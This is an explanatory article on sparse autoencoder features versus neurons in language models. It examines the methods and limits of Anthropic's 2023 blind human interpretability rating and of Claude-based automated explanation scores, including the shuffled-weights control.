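# Blind human ratings of sparse autoencoder features and neurons, and how well automated scores match them

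## Neurons, features and the two ways of scoring them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network by breaking it into components that a person can understand one at a time. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of the model turns every token into a list of numbers called the layer's activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that learns to rebuild the vector from a few active units out of a much larger set. Researchers call these learned units features. The usual argument for SAEs is that people find features easier to understand than neurons. The evidence comes partly from people who rate units (features or neurons) and partly from language models that do a similar job on a far larger scale.

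### From neurons to features

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. An observer who sees such a neuron fire cannot tell which of those concepts is present. A monosemantic unit responds to only one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a one-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

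A common explanation is superposition. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network could represent more concepts by giving each its own direction, spread over many neurons and not quite perpendicular to the others. The concepts then interfere with one another because their directions overlap. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), superposition is useful only if each concept is rarely active, because few of the overlaps then matter at once.

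Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Ordinary training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Partly for this reason, the Anthropic team stopped trying to build a model with monosemantic neurons and decomposed a trained model instead.

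An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes a list of feature activations $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ holds the pattern that one feature detects, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

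$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature in the space of neurons, which makes the rebuilt vector a weighted sum of the directions of whichever features are active. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise a loss, averaged over a large collection of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, and it pushes most activations to zero. The columns of $W_d$ keep a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely learned 4,096 features from the activations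 of 512 neurons, after training on 8 billion activation vectors.

Later designs mostly change the method of enforcing sparsity. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the penalty above also shrinks the activations it leaves nonzero. TopK SAEs instead keep a fixed number of features per input, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a feature counts as off.

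None of these losses contains a term for whether people can understand the features, so someone has to look at the features to check. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could in theory rebuild every vector perfectly and still give no useful insight into the model.

### What a rater sees

A rater mainly sees short passages from a large corpus in which the unit is active, with the activating tokens highlighted. In Bricken and colleagues' interface, each example shows one token with four tokens of context on either side. The examples come from several activation intervals, which are bands of activation strength between zero and the highest value the unit reaches. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues also used examples at varying strengths in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), for which they trained SAEs on Claude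 3 Sonnet, a much larger Anthropic model.

The weaker intervals are included because strong activations alone make a unit look more interpretable than it is. Cunningham and colleagues plotted one coordinate of a model's activations and found that apostrophes made up a large fraction of the tokens at its highest values but explained very little of its behaviour in the middle and lower ranges. A rater who saw only the top examples might well have concluded that the coordinate represented apostrophes.

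Features are also less specific at low activations. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the model's training text. When the feature is barely active, 25% of the tokens it fires on are Arabic script, compared with 98% above an activation of 5. Raters have to judge how harshly to mark a unit for its weak activations, and they may differ.

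The display also lists the output tokens that the unit makes more likely. Researchers find them by multiplying the unit's direction by the model's later weights, which approximates its effect on every token in the vocabulary. For a feature that fires on DNA sequences, the top tokens are strings such as AGT and GCC. This is a useful check on an interpretation because SAE training doesn't use those later weights. When a feature both fires on DNA and raises the probability of DNA tokens, the match is therefore unlikely to be an accident of how the SAE learned.

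### Human judgement and automated prediction

A person can rate a unit directly from this display by forming a hypothesis about what the unit responds to, checking it against the examples and the output tokens, and scoring how well it holds up. Bricken and colleagues trusted this measure at least as much as any other, but it is slow. SAEs can have millions of features, and in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) consider it infeasible to interpret each one by hand. They estimate that having a language model write explanations for a million features costs $200.

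*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI in May 2023, introduced the automated alternative. Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders devised the scoring. An explainer model receives passages in which a neuron fires strongly, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation. A simulator model receives only the explanation and some new passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

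When Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE features, they split 50,000 lines of web text into 64-token fragments, found the 20 that activated each feature most strongly, and showed GPT-4 five of them. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. A feature that GPT-4 explained as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. One explained as legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one explained as actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, slightly worse than no prediction.

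OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. It reported in a summary under the same title that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

The choice of test passages matters. Purely random text would be the fairest test, but most units rarely fire on it, so a small sample may contain nothing to predict. Adding the passages that activate the unit most strongly fixes this, but the simulator can then do well just by telling large activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues, who used Anthropic's model Claude for both jobs, instead drew passages from the full range of activation intervals. Paulo and colleagues simplified the task by having a judge model read the explanation and pick out the passages that activate the feature, without predicting a strength for each token. *SAEBench*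 uses a test of this kind.

Human raters judge the unit itself, while a simulation score also depends on the explanation a model wrote and on how well the simulating model uses it. A low score could therefore result from a problem with any of the three. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the explainer can affect the score. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, a simpler prompt layout raised the average score of the same randomly chosen GPT-2 neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the gain almost disappeared.

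The OpenAI team compared its scores with human opinion. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) say in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that people preferred the explanations that scored well. This is reassuring about the explanations, but preferring one explanation to another is a different judgement from deciding how understandable a unit is.

### Why raters work blind

Someone who has spent months training an SAE has good reason to hope that its features make sense, and that hope can influence how they interpret ambiguous examples. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* describes how people preferentially notice and recall what confirms their beliefs, so a researcher's expectations affect the data they record. Observers work blind when they do not know which group each subject belongs to. In a blind rating of units, the rater does not know whether a unit is a feature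 or a neuron, or which SAE a feature comes from.

Medical research gives some idea of how much unblinded assessment can inflate results. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* cites a meta-analysis of animal studies of multiple sclerosis in which unblinded assessment was associated with average effects about 40% larger. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that blinding the assessors made a negligible difference when objective and subjective outcomes from clinical trials were pooled, but that unblinded assessment exaggerated the benefit of treatment for subjective outcomes alone. A rating of how well one can explain a unit is highly subjective, so the finding for subjective outcomes seems more relevant here.

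It also matters what information is hidden from the rater. Lee and colleagues had five of the paper's authors rate explanations of neurons, because they thought the task too demanding for crowd workers, and hid which prompt had produced each explanation. This guards against bias in comparing prompts, but would not do so in comparing neurons with features, which their study did not do.

### Measuring agreement

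Studies in this area use three statistics to express how well two sets of numbers match. The Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks, so only the order of the values counts. Suppose that a unit's true activations on four tokens are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and that two simulators try to predict them:

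| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | | |
| Simulator A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Simulator B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

Simulator A ranks the activations correctly but badly underestimates the peak, while simulator B predicts the peak exactly but reverses the order of the weak activations. B scores slightly higher on Pearson correlation, and A scores much higher on Spearman correlation. The simulation score is normally a Pearson correlation. Bricken and colleagues mainly used Spearman, and found that the choice made almost no difference to their overall results.

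Correlation is also used to compare human ratings with automated scores across a set of units. It does not measure differences in severity, so two raters' scores correlate perfectly even if one rater always gives exactly one point less than the other.

For verdicts in categories, such as "interpretable" or "not interpretable", the usual measure of inter-rater agreement (how closely two people's judgements of the same units match) is Cohen's kappa. Two raters will agree some of the time by luck, and kappa removes that part. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as

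$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

If two raters agree on 80 of 100 units and each calls half of the units interpretable, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each rater instead calls 85 of the 100 interpretable, chance agreement rises to 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, and the same 80 matches give a kappa of only 0.22. When most units in a sample are interpretable, raters can therefore have high raw agreement even if they hardly agree on which units are not.

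Human ratings and language models' scores can agree that features are easier to understand than neurons on average without agreeing about individual features or neurons. Suppose an automated score were 0.5 for every feature and 0.1 for every neuron. It would match the overall result of the 2023 blind rating, in which features came out well ahead, but nobody could use it to find the good features in an SAE. It would even correlate well with human ratings across a mixed sample of features and neurons, purely because of the gap between the groups. A fair test of agreement on individual features has to look among features alone, where the inconsistency of human ratings limits how high any score's correlation with them can go. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

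## The 2023 blind rating: sampling, rubric and results

Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons in a deliberately simple transformer, the standard design for language models. It has one attention block, which moves information between tokens, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), the layer that contains the 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Because the model has only one layer, a unit's effect on the next-token prediction is approximately proportional to its activation. The list of output tokens that a unit promotes is therefore unusually reliable, and the human rating is based partly on that list. They accept that, for the same reason, their results may generalise less well to models with many layers.

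The researchers had already studied a handful of features in detail, including the ones for Arabic script and DNA. They had chosen these for ease of analysis, so they needed a random sample to learn about the typical feature.

### Which units and examples the rater saw

Bricken and colleagues excluded 460 of the SAE's 4,096 features (11%), leaving 3,636 candidates for rating. Of the excluded features, 168 were dead, meaning that they stayed off across 100 million dataset examples. The other 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million and had other unusual properties.

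Leaving out the dead features was reasonable, since there is nothing to rate. Leaving out the 292 very rare ones is more debatable because they do sometimes fire, but it probably made little difference. If the sample had included them in proportion and every one had scored zero, they would have made up about 7% of the rated features, and the median would have dropped only to the original 46th percentile.

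The same decision could matter much more for another SAE. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the work on a different one-layer model and published a summary alongside the paper. A significant fraction of his features were interpretable, but more than half of all his features belonged to a cluster that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all the features in that cluster detected the same direction, which Nanda could not interpret. A median that excluded the cluster would cover less than half of that SAE's features.

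For the remaining units, the team sampled evenly from 11 activation intervals of equal width. Their earlier work had concentrated on the strongest examples, which they saw as a weakness and wanted to correct. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to legal citations, and about half as strongly to Portuguese text and to closing brackets in code. The 20 strongest examples might all be legal citations, and the Portuguese and the brackets would appear only in the middle intervals.

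Equal-width intervals hide how common each level of activation is. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens and 800 of those activations fall in the lowest interval. That interval supplies one eleventh of the sample but contains four fifths of the activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticises the evenly spaced intervals in Anthropic's 2024 follow-up, and suggests that the display should at least give the share of activations in each one. The alternative is to use deciles, ten groups containing equal numbers of activations. In this example, eight of the ten deciles would come from the lowest interval.

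There is still a reasonable case for equal widths. A strong activation changes the model's output more than a weak one, so it arguably matters more whether people can interpret it. For example, Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires, but the other 19% mostly activate it weakly, so they contribute less than 19% of its total activation. Equal widths are a compromise between looking only at the strongest examples and giving every activation the same weight, but the resulting ratings can't be used to estimate what proportion of a typical feature's activations make sense.

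### The six-step rubric

Nick Turner and Adam Jermyn, two of the paper's authors, wrote the rubric. Jermyn then did all the scoring, working blind. The steps are:

1. Form an interpretation of the unit from its activations in all the intervals and from the output tokens it promotes. This step carries no points.
2. Rate your confidence in the interpretation, from 0 to 3.
3. Rate how well the highlighted, high-activation tokens fit the interpretation, from 0 to 5.
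4. Rate how well the promoted output tokens fit it, from 0 to 3.
5. If some of the promoted tokens do not fit, give 1 point if their effects are clearly separate in size from the effects on the tokens that do fit. Otherwise, give 0.
6. Rate how specific the interpretation is, from 0 to 3.

The maximum score is 14, although these points add up to 15. A unit earns full marks on step 4 only if all its promoted tokens fit, and step 5 then does not apply and scores 0. Steps 4 and 5 can therefore add at most 3 points together, so a unit with a few stray output tokens (2 points on step 4 and 1 on step 5) can tie with a unit that has none.

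Superposition justifies step 5. Because the directions in a network overlap, a unit will slightly raise the probability of some tokens unrelated to its main role. The Arabic feature's effects on most of the vocabulary cluster around zero, while its effects on a much smaller group of Arabic characters are well above that. If a unit's effect on an unrelated token is much smaller than its effects on the tokens that fit the interpretation, it is probably interference and shouldn't count heavily against the interpretation.

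The rubric might apply as follows to an invented feature that fires on recipe measurements, such as "tablespoons" and "cups". In a strong interval, every highlighted token is a cooking measurement. In a weak interval, the feature also fires on "cup" in reports about the World Cup and on "half" in "half an hour". The feature promotes tokens such as "flour", "sugar" and "butter" and, much more weakly, a few unrelated names. The weak examples leave the rater fairly confident but not certain. The invented neuron is the one described above, which responds to legal citations, Portuguese and closing brackets.

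| Step | Maximum | Feature, strong interval | Feature, weak interval | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Confidence | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Fit of activating tokens | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4. Fit of output tokens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5. Separation in effect size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Specificity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 10 | 0 |

The neuron scores zero because the rater finds nothing its examples have in common, and without an interpretation the rater can't express confidence in one or judge whether the tokens fit it. A more lenient rater might settle for "formal or foreign text" and give 1 point for confidence, 2 for the activating tokens and 1 for the output tokens, a total of 4. A rater who accepted a list as an interpretation ("legal citations, Portuguese or closing brackets") could give a much higher score, since all the examples would fit and only the specificity score would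 clearly be lower. The rubric doesn't forbid lists, but Jermyn evidently did not use them freely, or neurons would have scored better.

The rubric also gives no points for sensitivity, which is how reliably a unit fires when its concept is present. The Arabic feature does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", because a different feature covers it. The correlation between a feature's activations and a simple automatic detector of its script was 0.74 for the Arabic feature and 0.55 for a Hebrew one. Bricken and colleagues prioritized specificity because a unit that merely misses some cases of a single concept is not polysemantic. That is sensible for a comparison with neurons, but a feature with a high score may still be a poor detector of the concept the rater named.

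### What the annotator found

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median neuron scored 0, and the median feature interval scored 12. The authors considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8, a threshold they describe as very subjective.

A median of 0 means that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about at least half of the neurons. A median of 12 is only 2 points below the maximum, so at least half of the feature intervals must have scored 3 or more out of 5 for the fit of their activating tokens. The gap is very large for a 14-point scale, probably in part because a unit with no interpretation scores zero on every step of the rubric, while a unit with a plausible one tends to score points on several steps. The scores may therefore be closer to a yes-or-no verdict than the scale suggests.

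A score of zero also does not prove that a feature or neuron is uninterpretable. The authors mention that some features made no sense at first but became clear on closer inspection, and the same could be true of some neurons. It seems unlikely to be true of most neurons, because a typical polysemantic neuron responds to many unrelated contexts.

The features did less well at low activations, where the examples were less consistent with the overall interpretation. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have learned directions that are slightly wrong. Some simple geometry shows why an error of this kind would appear mainly in the weaker intervals. Suppose that the learned direction is 15 degrees away from the direction the model uses for a concept, and that it leans towards an unrelated concept whose direction is perpendicular to the first. The feature's response to each concept is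 roughly proportional to the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos 15^\circ \approx 0.97 \qquad \cos 75^\circ \approx 0.26$$

If the two concepts occur with equal strength, the unrelated one activates the feature about a quarter as much as the right one, so its examples will appear only in the lower intervals. The SAE's learned offsets can suppress some of these weak responses, but not necessarily all. A feature with messy weak activations may therefore be a slightly blurred version of a clean one, a less serious problem than a polysemantic neuron's several strong and unrelated responses. This is only one possible explanation, and the authors acknowledge elsewhere that some polysemanticity may be hidden in the low activations.

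The evidence for the pattern is also fairly thin. If the 412 scores were spread evenly over the 11 intervals, each interval would have about 37, including those for neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe the sample of features as large and random in their summary of results, but in the body of the paper they say the number of scored samples is small because the method is labour intensive. The second description seems fairer. The sample was big enough to show a 12-point difference between features and neurons, but too small to show much about differences among features.

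### Shared points and a single rater

The 412 scores are not independent, because each unit contributed about 2.5 intervals on average and most of the rubric concerns the unit as a whole. Confidence, specificity, the fit of the output tokens and the separation in effect size should be the same for every interval of a unit. Only step 3, worth 5 of the 14 points, appears to depend on the interval, so the intervals of one unit can share up to 9 points. In the recipe example, the strong and weak intervals have 8 points in common.

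A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of how much information this costs. If there are $N$ scores, with $m$ scores per unit and a correlation of $\rho$ between the scores of the same unit, the effective number of independent scores is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Bricken and colleagues do not report $\rho$. If it were 0.8, the 412 scores would be equivalent to about 184 independent ones, and if it were 1, they would be equivalent to 162, the number of units. The number of units is therefore a better measure of the experiment's size than the number of scores. This doesn't threaten the main result, because 162 units are plenty to detect such a wide gap.

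The shared points also mean that an interval can pass the threshold of 8 when its own examples don't fit the interpretation. If a unit earned full marks on every other step but none of the tokens in one of its weak intervals fit, that interval would still score 9 and count as quite interpretable. In practice, a rater who noticed the mismatch would probably lower the confidence score, since the interpretation is supposed to cover all the intervals. Step 3 alone is a better measure of whether weak activations make sense.

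A bigger limitation is that Jermyn was the only rater. Without a second set of scores, we can't calculate inter-rater agreement or tell how much of the variation in scores among features comes from the features themselves and how much from Jermyn's judgement at the time. Some later work has used more raters. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, four people and two AI models rated images representing 100 SAE features without knowing which method had produced them.

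The lack of a second rater affects some conclusions much more than others. If Jermyn scored more generously than most people would, that raised the scores of both neurons and features, so the comparison between them still holds. The median of 12 is less reliable, because the rubric gives a range for each step but does not define the points within it. One rater might give 3 out of 5 when most of the tokens fit, and another might give 4. A difference of one point on each of the four main steps would be enough to lower the median from 12 to 8, which is no longer above the authors' threshold. The ranking of individual features is the least reliable, because two raters with the same average severity can still disagree about which features deserve higher scores.

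Jermyn helped write the rubric, was one of the three main drafters of the paper, and worked on its analysis of how features split in larger SAEs. An expert can recognise patterns that a newcomer would miss, and a co-author of the rubric knows what each step means. But the scores show how interpretable the units are to someone who has spent a long time looking at similar features, rather than to a typical observer.

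A related concern is how the team developed the SAE. They found no single number that showed whether training had worked, so they used several guides, including whether the features looked interpretable. The team therefore chose its methods partly by what its own members found understandable, and a team member then rated the result. Nobody had tuned the neurons this way. Choosing methods that produce understandable features is reasonable, since that is the purpose of an SAE, but raters from outside the team would have provided a better test. Nanda's replication only partly addresses this concern because it was not a blind comparison.

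### Whether the rating was really blind

Jermyn may have been able to tell many of the features from the neurons without labels. The sparsity penalty makes features fire rarely, so a feature's examples may have fewer highlighted tokens around the central one. Some features are also easy to recognise. Bricken and colleagues were surprised by how many features respond to one common word in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical writing, and one of their larger SAEs had over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the". Someone who had browsed these features would have good reason to suspect that a unit of this type came from an SAE.

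How clean a unit looks can itself hint at whether it is a feature or a neuron. Raters who expect features to be cleaner will tend to assume that a clean-looking unit is a feature, and may then judge its borderline examples more generously than those of a messy unit. This would exaggerate a real difference, and no change to the display could remove the effect completely.

As a partial check, the rater could guess whether each unit is a feature or a neuron as well as scoring it. If neurons mistaken for features scored no better than equally clean neurons identified correctly, the rater's expectations probably had little influence. Another check would be to mix in features from an SAE trained on a network with random weights. These would fire sparsely, like real features, but wouldn't reflect anything the network had learned. Bricken and colleagues trained such an SAE on a copy of their model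 with shuffled weights, though they used it mainly to check whether features reflect the model or just the text.

Imperfect blinding is unlikely to explain most of the result. A biased rater could easily add a point for confidence or remove one for specificity, but only an extreme bias would give equally interpretable units medians of 0 and 12. A smaller effect is much harder to rule out, and unbiased medians might have been 2 and 10, for example.

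### What a score of 12 means

Bricken and colleagues write that a score of 12 means the annotator had a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis that made sense of the output tokens. One early reader accepted that features were much more interpretable than neurons, but found the description of the rating vague and was unsure how useful the interpretations were in absolute terms.

This doubt seems justified. The rubric measures how well an interpretation fits the examples shown, but it does not require anyone to use the interpretation, for example to predict how the model will behave on new text. Scoring higher than neurons is also a weak test when the median neuron scores zero. A feature could score far above that median and still do little to explain why the model produced a particular output.

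A high median also doesn't account for the parts of the model that the features leave out. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, they kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. The other 21% depends on information the SAE failed to capture, so even a perfect score for every feature would leave it unexplained. Bricken and colleagues advise treating the 79% with a good deal of caution, partly because recovering each further portion of the loss may take more and more features.

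The random sample weighted every feature equally, whether it fired on one token in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. If the features with the largest effects were harder to interpret than the rest, the median would overstate how much of the model's behaviour people can understand. Bricken and colleagues list a few caveats to their human and automated experiments. The last seems to concern this issue, because they invite readers to evaluate it by sorting the features by importance measures such as maximum activation and density. They respond to the caveats by saying that they have inspected many features and do not believe these problems affect the results.

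That reply relies on the unblinded impressions of the people who built the SAE, so a second blind rating would be more convincing. But they published the examples and output tokens for every feature and for the neurons, and they encourage readers to sort them at random and repeat the experiment. This makes their claim easier for an outsider to check than most claims about interpretability.

Finally, a feature can make sense to a person without showing that the network has learned anything. The SAE trained on shuffled weights also produced readable features, many of which respond to a single token such as "file" or "nature". Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, that common automated measures often fail to separate SAEs trained on real networks from those trained on random ones. The human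 rubric partly guards against this because up to 3 of its points depend on the output tokens, which SAE training does not use, but a unit could still score 11 without any of those points.

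## Automated scores for the same units, and where they parted from the human ratings

The 2023 blind rating covered only 162 units because a person had to score each one. To test many more, Bricken and colleagues had Claude 2 explain units and then predict their behaviour from the explanations. Features scored higher than neurons on this automated test, as they had in the human ratings. But features from a network with scrambled weights also scored higher than those from the real network, which was the reverse of the human result.

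### How Claude scored a unit

Claude handled each unit in two separate conversations, one to write the explanation and one to test it. The team drew the examples for both from the same kinds of text, but kept the two sets apart:

| Source of examples | Writing the explanation | Testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two from each | 24 | 24 |
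| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The unit's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The examples in the last row catch explanations that are too broad. If a feature fires on "the" only in text about machine learning, these examples show "the" in other kinds of writing. An explanation that mentioned only the word would lead Claude to predict activations that don't occur.

While writing the explanation, Claude also saw the output tokens that the unit makes most and least likely, the interval each example came from, and eight demonstrations that people had prepared using other features. The team asked for a short explanation that did not give specific tokens as examples. In the test, Claude saw the explanation, the demonstrations and the 60 new examples in random order. It predicted a whole-number activation from 0 to 9 for each of the nine tokens in every example, making 540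 predictions per unit. The score is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the true activations.

Take the invented feature that fires on recipe measurements, and suppose that one test example reads "Slowly add two heaped cups of flour and stir". Claude's predictions might look like this:

| | Slowly | add | two | heaped | cups | of | flour | and | stir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
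| True activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank of true activation | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rank of prediction | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The seven zeros in each row share ranks 1 to 7, so each gets the average, 4. After subtracting the mean rank of 5, the products of the paired ranks add up to 16 and the squares in each row add up to 32, so the correlation is 16/32, or 0.50. A Pearson correlation of the raw numbers would be 0.90, because Claude predicted the one large activation almost correctly. The real test ranks all 540 tokens together, so a single example matters much less.

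Sometimes Claude predicted the same value for every token, most often 0. Correlation is undefined when the predictions don't vary, so the team recorded a score of zero. This seems fair, since an explanation that doesn't help distinguish between tokens is useless. But it means a score of zero can result from identical predictions as well as from varied predictions that were bad.

Claude predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons. A flaw in the pipeline might have affected this result. Claude sometimes failed to mark off its final explanation, so the test included all of its reasoning, which could reveal specific words that the unit fires on. This happened for 19% of neurons and 13% of features, so any advantage would have gone mostly to the neurons. The long explanations also did not score significantly differently from the short ones.

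Claude therefore had much the same evidence as the human annotator, including weak activations and output tokens. However, Bricken and colleagues compare the human and automated scores only by group, and do not report how closely they matched on individual units. The activation score also leaves out whether a unit's output tokens make sense, which the human rubric includes.

### The test on output tokens

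A separate automated test covered the units' outputs. Claude received the explanation it had written, along with 100 tokens from the vocabulary, and judged whether each token could plausibly come next after the unit fired. Fifty of the tokens were random, and the other fifty were ones the unit promotes, excluding the top ten, which Claude had seen when it wrote the explanation. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

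| | Average accuracy | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 74% | 74% |
| Neurons | 58% | 53% |

The average for neurons is five points above the median, probably because a minority of neurons with sensible outputs pull it up. Accuracy for the typical neuron is barely above chance. With 100 tokens, guessing gives an accuracy between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so 53% on one neuron is no evidence that the explanation captures anything about its outputs.

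The result for features is clearly above chance, but it isn't fully independent of the explanation, because Claude wrote each explanation after seeing the ten tokens that the unit promotes most. If those were "flour", "sugar" and other ingredients, the explanation might mention cooking for that reason alone, and Claude could then recognise "butter" further down the list. High accuracy therefore shows that a feature's promoted tokens have something in common, but doesn't prove that they match the text on which the feature fires.

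### Scrambled weights and a higher score

Bricken and colleagues ran the same tests on a control, the SAE they had trained on a copy of their network with shuffled weights. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys what the network has learned. If a score measures how well an SAE recovers something the network learned, the control should score poorly.

It did so on output tokens, with a median accuracy of 50%. This was almost inevitable because the team had also shuffled the weights that link a feature to the output tokens, so the promoted tokens would have been random no matter how sensible the feature's activations were.

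On activations, the control's median score was higher than that of the real features because many of the control's features respond to a single token. The team counted a feature as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its strongest interval. The control had more of these features than the real SAE did, and they were purer, often firing on the same token even in their weakest intervals.

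An SAE can find such features even in a network that has learned nothing. Each token still enters the shuffled network as its own fixed list of numbers, so it produces a recognisable pattern of activations, and the SAE can devote a feature to that pattern. The feature's activations are very easy to predict, because once an explanation identifies the word "file", Claude only has to give "file" a high number and everything else a zero. Even the 20 examples of top tokens in other contexts become easy, since the feature fires on "file" wherever it appears.

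Among features that were not single-token, the real ones scored higher than the control's, whose scores resembled those of the polysemantic neurons. So the real features' lead over neurons does not come only from easy single-token cases. The overall median favoured the control because of the mix of features, as some invented numbers illustrate:

| | Single-token features | Other features | Median | Mean |
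|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real SAE | 30%, all scoring 0.8 | 70%, all scoring 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Control | 60%, all scoring 0.9 | 40%, all scoring 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

When scores form two clusters, the median mostly depends on which cluster contains more than half of the features. Here, although four in ten of the control's features are close to useless, its median is much higher and its mean only slightly lower.

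The human ratings of the control also formed two clusters. Some control features scored 0, like the median neuron. The rest were readable but scored below the real features, in part because their output tokens added nothing to their scores.

The rubric's point values suggest that this part of the disagreement comes from what each method counts. A perfectly clear single-token feature from the control could still earn all 11 points that do not depend on output tokens, while a real feature interval with the median score of 12 must have earned between 9 and 11 of them. If the annotator had scored activations alone, the control's single-token features might well have matched or beaten the typical real feature.

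There is therefore little reason to think Claude misread the examples. Features that fire on one word are easy to predict, and in that sense they are interpretable. But a high score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned.

### Weighting the examples by how common they are

The activation test has another weakness, which comes from its choice of examples. Half of the 60 come from text that activates the unit, whereas most features fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this with what they call importance scoring. Every token in a random example gets a weight of 1, and every token in an example from activation interval $k$ gets a weight of

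$$w_k = d \times p_k$$

where $d$ is the fraction of all tokens on which the feature fires and $p_k$ is the share of its nonzero activations that fall in that interval. Examples of top tokens in other contexts take the weight of the strongest interval. The score is again a Spearman correlation, but with each token counted according to its weight.

In principle this is the right correction, but it makes the score depend almost entirely on the random examples. The 90 random tokens have a combined weight of 90. For a feature that fires on one token in a thousand, the other 450 tokens have a combined weight of less than 0.45.

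Suppose such a feature is either on or off, its activations are spread evenly over the 13 intervals, and it fires on 30 of the 540 test tokens, none of them random. Claude predicts every token correctly except one random token, on which it wrongly expects the feature to fire. Weighting lowers the score from 0.98 to about 0.05, because the mistake has a weight of 1 and the 30 correct detections have a combined weight of about 0.002.

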